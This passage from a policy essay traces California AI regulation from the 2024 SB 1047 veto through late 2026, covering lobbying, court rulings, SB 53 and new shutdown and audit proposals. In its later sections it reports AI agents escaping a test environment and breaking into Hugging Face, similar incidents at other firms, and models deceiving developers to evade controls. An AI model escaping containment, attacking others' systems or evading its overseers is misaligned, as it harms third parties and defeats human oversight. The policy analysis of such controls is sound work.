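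The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, drew the sharpest contrast between the veto and the signed bills. It accused Newsom of "addressing other AI-related challenges but ignoring catastrophic risks" in *CAIP Condemns Governor Newsom's Veto of Critical AI Regulation Bill* (2024). Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, said OpenAI had admitted that it could not rule out catastrophic harm from its newest model, o1-preview. "Ignoring" is too strong, given SB 896 and the expert group, although neither prevented a company from releasing a dangerous model.

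Mowshowitz thought society could deal with what he called mundane harms as they came up, but nobody could take back a model once it had escaped or its developer had published it. That is a reason to regulate catastrophic risk early, though it won't persuade people who doubt the risk is real, and it does little for teenagers whose classmates are already sharing fake nudes of them.

Others on this side were more hopeful. Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety, thought the debate had made developers more aware that courts could already hold them liable for failing to take reasonable care. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the bill imperfect but promising and pledged to look for a consensus the next year.

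The bill's supporters had little prospect of overriding the veto. An override requires a two-thirds vote in each house, or 54 votes in the 80-member Assembly, where SB 1047 had received 48.

### Consumer Watchdog and the other vetoes

Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, didn't accept that Newsom had been tough on present harms in the first place. In Consumer Watchdog's *Newsom Touts Regulating Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It*, Justin Kloczko listed four other technology bills that Newsom had vetoed:

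- AB 3061 would have made the state publish reports of collisions involving self-driving vehicles, and of cases where the automated system disengaged.
- AB 2286 would have required a human safety driver in heavy self-driving trucks.
- AB 1949 would have required a parent's consent before a business sold or shared the data of a child under 13, and the teenager's own consent from 13 to 17.
- AB 3048 would have made web browsers offer one setting that tells every site not to sell or share a user's data.

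According to Kloczko, Newsom gave reasons for at least some of these vetoes. He cited draft state regulations on self-driving vehicles, and he wrote that most browsers already had the privacy setting that AB 3048 would have required or allowed users to add it. Kloczko countered that the regulations were weaker than the bills and that Chrome, Safari and Edge, which together had nearly 90 percent of the market, had no such setting. California's privacy agency had cosponsored AB 3048.

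Collisions and the sale of children's data were already present harms in 2024, so these vetoes are hard to reconcile with the view that Newsom simply chose present harms over future ones. Kloczko instead pointed to the industry's influence. TechNet, a trade group whose members include Apple, Google and Meta, opposed all four bills as well as SB 1047, and CalChamber opposed all of them except AB 3061.

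But Kloczko picked these bills because Newsom had vetoed them. To show that industry opposition decided the outcome, he would also have to count the bills that TechNet opposed but Newsom signed. Two of the four were general privacy bills, although Kloczko considered AB 3048 "foundational to stopping discriminatory AI".

### Lobbying as an explanation

Many supporters of SB 1047 thought Newsom's stated reasons were not his real ones. Piper wrote that he was "in the pocket of lobbyists", and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, a cosponsor of the bill, blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry". Mowshowitz considered three motives plausible: sincere worry about innovation, successful lobbying and Newsom's presidential ambitions. Ball was the only person Mowshowitz found who took any of the message at face value.

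Brice described the industry's lobbying against the bill as intense and reported that OpenAI had urged Newsom not to sign. Consumer Watchdog also named Google, Meta and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator as part of the campaign. It listed Anthropic too, apparently by mistake. Brice reported that Anthropic's letter to Newsom took no explicit position, and the sponsors said the company considered the bill good on balance.

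Supporters of the bill also lobbied. More than 125 people from the entertainment industry signed a letter of support, and the sponsors counted over 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September. In a poll with questions Ball helped write, 62 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it, though few voters had thought much about the subject.

Powerful companies wanted a veto and got one, but that doesn't prove they caused it, since Newsom had his own worries about the industry's future in California. The most revealing evidence is an interview with Newsom quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. He called SB 1047 one of those rare bills where the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was". The remark shows that he was open to lobbying, but he may also just have been undecided.

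## What became of the signed laws and of frontier regulation, 2025 to 2026

At Dreamforce, Newsom had called some other AI bills "more surgical" than SB 1047, but two of the election laws he signed that day were struck down in court within a year. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies online as "Mr. Reagan", sued California as soon as Newsom signed them. Newsom had said that summer that a Kohls video with a faked voice of Kamala Harris should be illegal. The satire site The Babylon Bee and Elon Musk's company X Corp. also challenged the laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) and court records.

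### The signed laws in court

On August 5, 2025, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2655, which required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content. The law let candidates and officials sue platforms over users' fakes. Mendez ruled that all of it was overridden by Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996, which shields platforms from liability for most of what their users post. Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025) quotes him as saying no part of AB 2655 could be "salvaged". The court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) relies on Section 230, so it leaves open whether such a law would also violate the right to free speech.

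The same reasoning could threaten SB 981, which makes platforms remove sexual deepfakes. But that law matters less now because the federal Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

Mendez struck down AB 2839, the ban on spreading deceptive election material, on August 29, 2025, this time on free-speech grounds. Because the law restricted speech based on its content, California had to show that the law was the least restrictive way to protect elections. Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in honest elections but found that the law failed this test, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'* (2025). Satirists could publish a fake if they labeled it, but he held that requiring the label forced them to speak. He had already blocked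 most of AB 2839 in October 2024, so the law had little effect on the election that had prompted it.

A law on a "specific, known" risk, in the words of Newsom's veto message, is thus not necessarily on firmer legal ground than a law on a speculative one. Mendez agreed that deepfakes arguably posed significant risks to elections but objected to the remedy, saying the problem "cannot be quashed through censorship or legislative fiat", as The Washington Times (2025) reported.

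AB 2013, on training data, has done better so far. Musk's AI company xAI sued in late December 2025, just before the law took effect, arguing that it would expose trade secrets and compel speech. A district court refused to suspend the law, and the state has asked the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court to uphold that refusal. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports the state's argument that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency. That wording comes from an easier legal test than the one AB 2839 failed. A broad ruling against compelled disclosure could also endanger frontier laws that require developers to publish their safety plans.

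Lawmakers themselves delayed SB 942, the law on marking AI content. AB 853, which Newsom signed in October 2025, moved the law's start date from January 1 to August 2, 2026. It also partly closed a gap in the law by requiring large platforms, from 2027, to check what users post for hidden marks and show people the information they find.

As of December 2026, AB 2013 and SB 942 are in force, while AB 2655 and AB 2839 are not. Most of the other laws, including those on sexual deepfakes, performers and health care, took effect at the start of 2025. The state does not appear to have won a penalty from an AI company under any of these laws. It came closest in January 2026, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexual images that its chatbot Grok was making of real women and of children. SB 926 and AB 1831 deal with such images.

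### The expert report and SB 53

In June 2025, the group Newsom had appointed on the day of the veto published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes took no position on any particular bill. They recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and testing, that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of incidents, and that outside researchers be able to test models without fear of being sued.

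The experts partly agreed with Newsom about the compute threshold. TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* reports that they thought regulators should consider factors besides a model's size. But they also thought compute was the most useful cost-based measure for the time being, provided lawmakers combined it with other measures.

The experts gave less support to Newsom's demand for evidence before legislation. They pointed to the tobacco and oil industries, which had known more than the public about the harm their products did. If AI companies hold most of the evidence about their models, a government that waits for public proof may wait a long time, and disclosure rules are a way to get that evidence sooner. The experts also wrote that evidence of AI's contribution to weapons risks had grown since their March draft.

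Wiener used the report to shape SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped its $100 million cost threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a safety framework. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and revives CalCompute, the public computing cluster.

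SB 53 left out SB 1047's kill switch, yearly audits and ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, compared with 72 hours under SB 1047, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about a tenth of what SB 1047 would have allowed for a first violation on a model just over its threshold. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises lawmakers, described SB 53's requirements as largely about public reporting.

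SB 53 addresses the same dangers as SB 1047 but is a different kind of law. A company that published a poor safety framework and followed it could comply with much of SB 53, whereas SB 1047 would have let a court consider whether the framework amounted to reasonable care. SB 53's advantage is that the state did not have to decide in advance which precautions were good enough. The law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*.

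### The chatbot veto of October 2025

Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had also written AB 2930. Companion chatbots are programs that imitate a friend or partner, and the bill would have kept children from any that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual conversation. Newsom supported the aim but feared that such a broad rule could amount to a total ban for minors.

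By then, parents were suing chatbot companies over their children's suicides, so nobody could call this danger hypothetical, as Lofgren had done with the dangers SB 1047 addressed. Newsom instead signed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. He also vetoed SB 7, which would have limited employers' use of automated systems to discipline and fire workers.

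In 2025, Newsom signed a bill on catastrophic risk and vetoed two demanding bills on present harms. For both frontier models and chatbots, he chose the lighter of two approaches. He returned to protecting children on September 10, 2026, when he signed 13 bills on children and technology.

### The break-in that SB 53 missed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

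The law's definition of a critical safety incident makes this plausible. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The only other category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model can break into another company's computers without meeting any of these criteria.

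On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It was the first major AI company to do so, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve security throughout development. But it defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise that company's confidential information. That definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack, but it would exclude a model that disabled its own developer's safeguards without affecting anyone outside the company.

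Wiener drew a broader lesson. He told Pho that Newsom should have gone with the original bill.

### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

The first uncertainty is whether the models exceeded SB 1047's computing and cost thresholds. The most advanced models of a company of OpenAI's size probably did, but Kaplan's figures for Anthropic show that this isn't certain.

If the models were covered, it would have mattered less than under many laws that OpenAI had not released them, because SB 1047's duties began before training. In the bill's text in AGORA, a model acting on its own without a user's request is a safety incident, and so is a critical failure of the controls on it. OpenAI had asked its agents to do hacking exercises but not to attack Hugging Face, and the isolation of the test environment had clearly failed.

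The harder condition was that an incident had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm. The break-in was almost certainly too small to be a critical harm. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the attack revealed an existing danger without increasing it. The state could have replied that agents loose on the internet with working attack methods are more dangerous than agents in a sealed test. The state's reading seems better, because the alternative would excuse developers from reporting most near misses. SB 1047 did not require anyone to have been hurt, whereas three of SB 53's four incident categories require actual harm.

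SB 1047 would probably have required a report within 72 hours, but it is much less clear that it would have prevented the attack. Its pre-training security rules were mainly meant to keep outsiders away from a model, and the bill required the full assessment for critical harm only before release or wider use. The kill switch would have helped only once someone at OpenAI had noticed what the agents were doing. A yearly audit might have found weaknesses in the test environment if the auditor had looked there.

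Under SB 1047, the attorney general could also have sought penalties against OpenAI if a violation harmed property or threatened public safety. OpenAI's failure to follow its own protocol would have been a violation, but an escape from a test would not automatically have been one.

### Newsom's September order

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents soon after OpenAI did. In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and several industry leaders endorsed it. The industry no longer mostly wanted Newsom to leave frontier models alone.

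Newsom first signed two laws on third-party AI auditors. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a framework for independent organizations that assess the safety of models. The state is to certify these organizations by 2028. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

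Keeping evaluators independent of AI companies is a problem. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack using $400,000 worth of AI computing that OpenAI paid for. METR may have been fair, but few outsiders could afford such an inquiry without the company's help.

On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes in the law by November 16, including how the state could require outside evaluators at AI companies, independent checks of the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, and a kill switch. He also wanted companies to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", which would cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, called the order a "change of tune" because SB 1047 had contained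 some of the same measures. The order did not itself impose a kill switch, and Newsom needed the legislature to do so.

### The November report compared with SB 1047

Newsom's administration published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on November 18. The Government Operations Agency wrote the 85-page report with advice from four outside experts and the state's emergency office. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the report's proposals, most of which go further than SB 1047.

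| Subject | SB 1047 | November 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each developer writes its own protocol and takes reasonable care | The state sets baseline standards for all AI developers |
| Outside checks | An audit every year | Independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut down the copies it controls | The developer needs a verified shutdown plan, and the state can order a shutdown in an emergency |
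| Incidents | Reports within 72 hours if the risk of critical harm rises | Reports on a wider range of incidents |
| AI that designs its successors | No specific rule | The state can cap its development and use |
| Unreasonably dangerous models | No release | Not among the headline proposals |

The state's shutdown power is the largest change. Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to go to court to stop a dangerous model, which could take too long if agents were already attacking other systems. An emergency order would be faster, but officials would need information about what was happening, much of it from the developer, and the ability to judge it. An order also could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. SB 1047 had the same limit.

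The baseline standards address one of Newsom's complaints about SB 1047, that it ignored smaller models. They could still be open to another of his complaints, that the bill burdened even basic functions. That depends largely on whether "all" includes every small company with a chatbot and on how demanding the baseline is.

The cap concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Lawmakers in 2024 wrote nothing specific about it. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI praised the report for including a ban, but the governor's office described a power to set limits, and a future governor might never use that power. Bullock's comment appears in Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), a collection of endorsements from Newsom's office, so it is a poor guide to what critics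 thought.

Newsom attributes his new position to recent incidents and to the federal government's "reckless failure" to oversee AI. The incidents are the kind of evidence he had said was missing. Citing federal inaction is consistent with his veto message, which acknowledged that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. But the proposals also include parts of SB 1047 that the veto message had not objected to, such as outside audits and a shutdown plan.

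### A special session or a new governor

Newsom had little time left to turn the report into law. In September he had suggested a special session of the legislature, which could bring new laws into force sooner than the regular calendar allows. On November 23 he said he would love to call one, "but I need a partner", according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). Legislative leaders had not publicly agreed.

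By December 1, a special session under Newsom looked unlikely. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, reported that the decision would more likely fall to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January. Newsom instead planned an executive order for the following week, so that agencies could start preparing for laws that he expected would pass within months. Becerra called the November report "a starting point that I will build on". He promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reports and "real shutdown authority", but had not committed to a special session.

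Attorney General Bonta and a state senator proposed "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. On December 7, the day the new legislature was due to be sworn in, senators introduced a package that includes emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Another bill, the Assure Act, would put outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).
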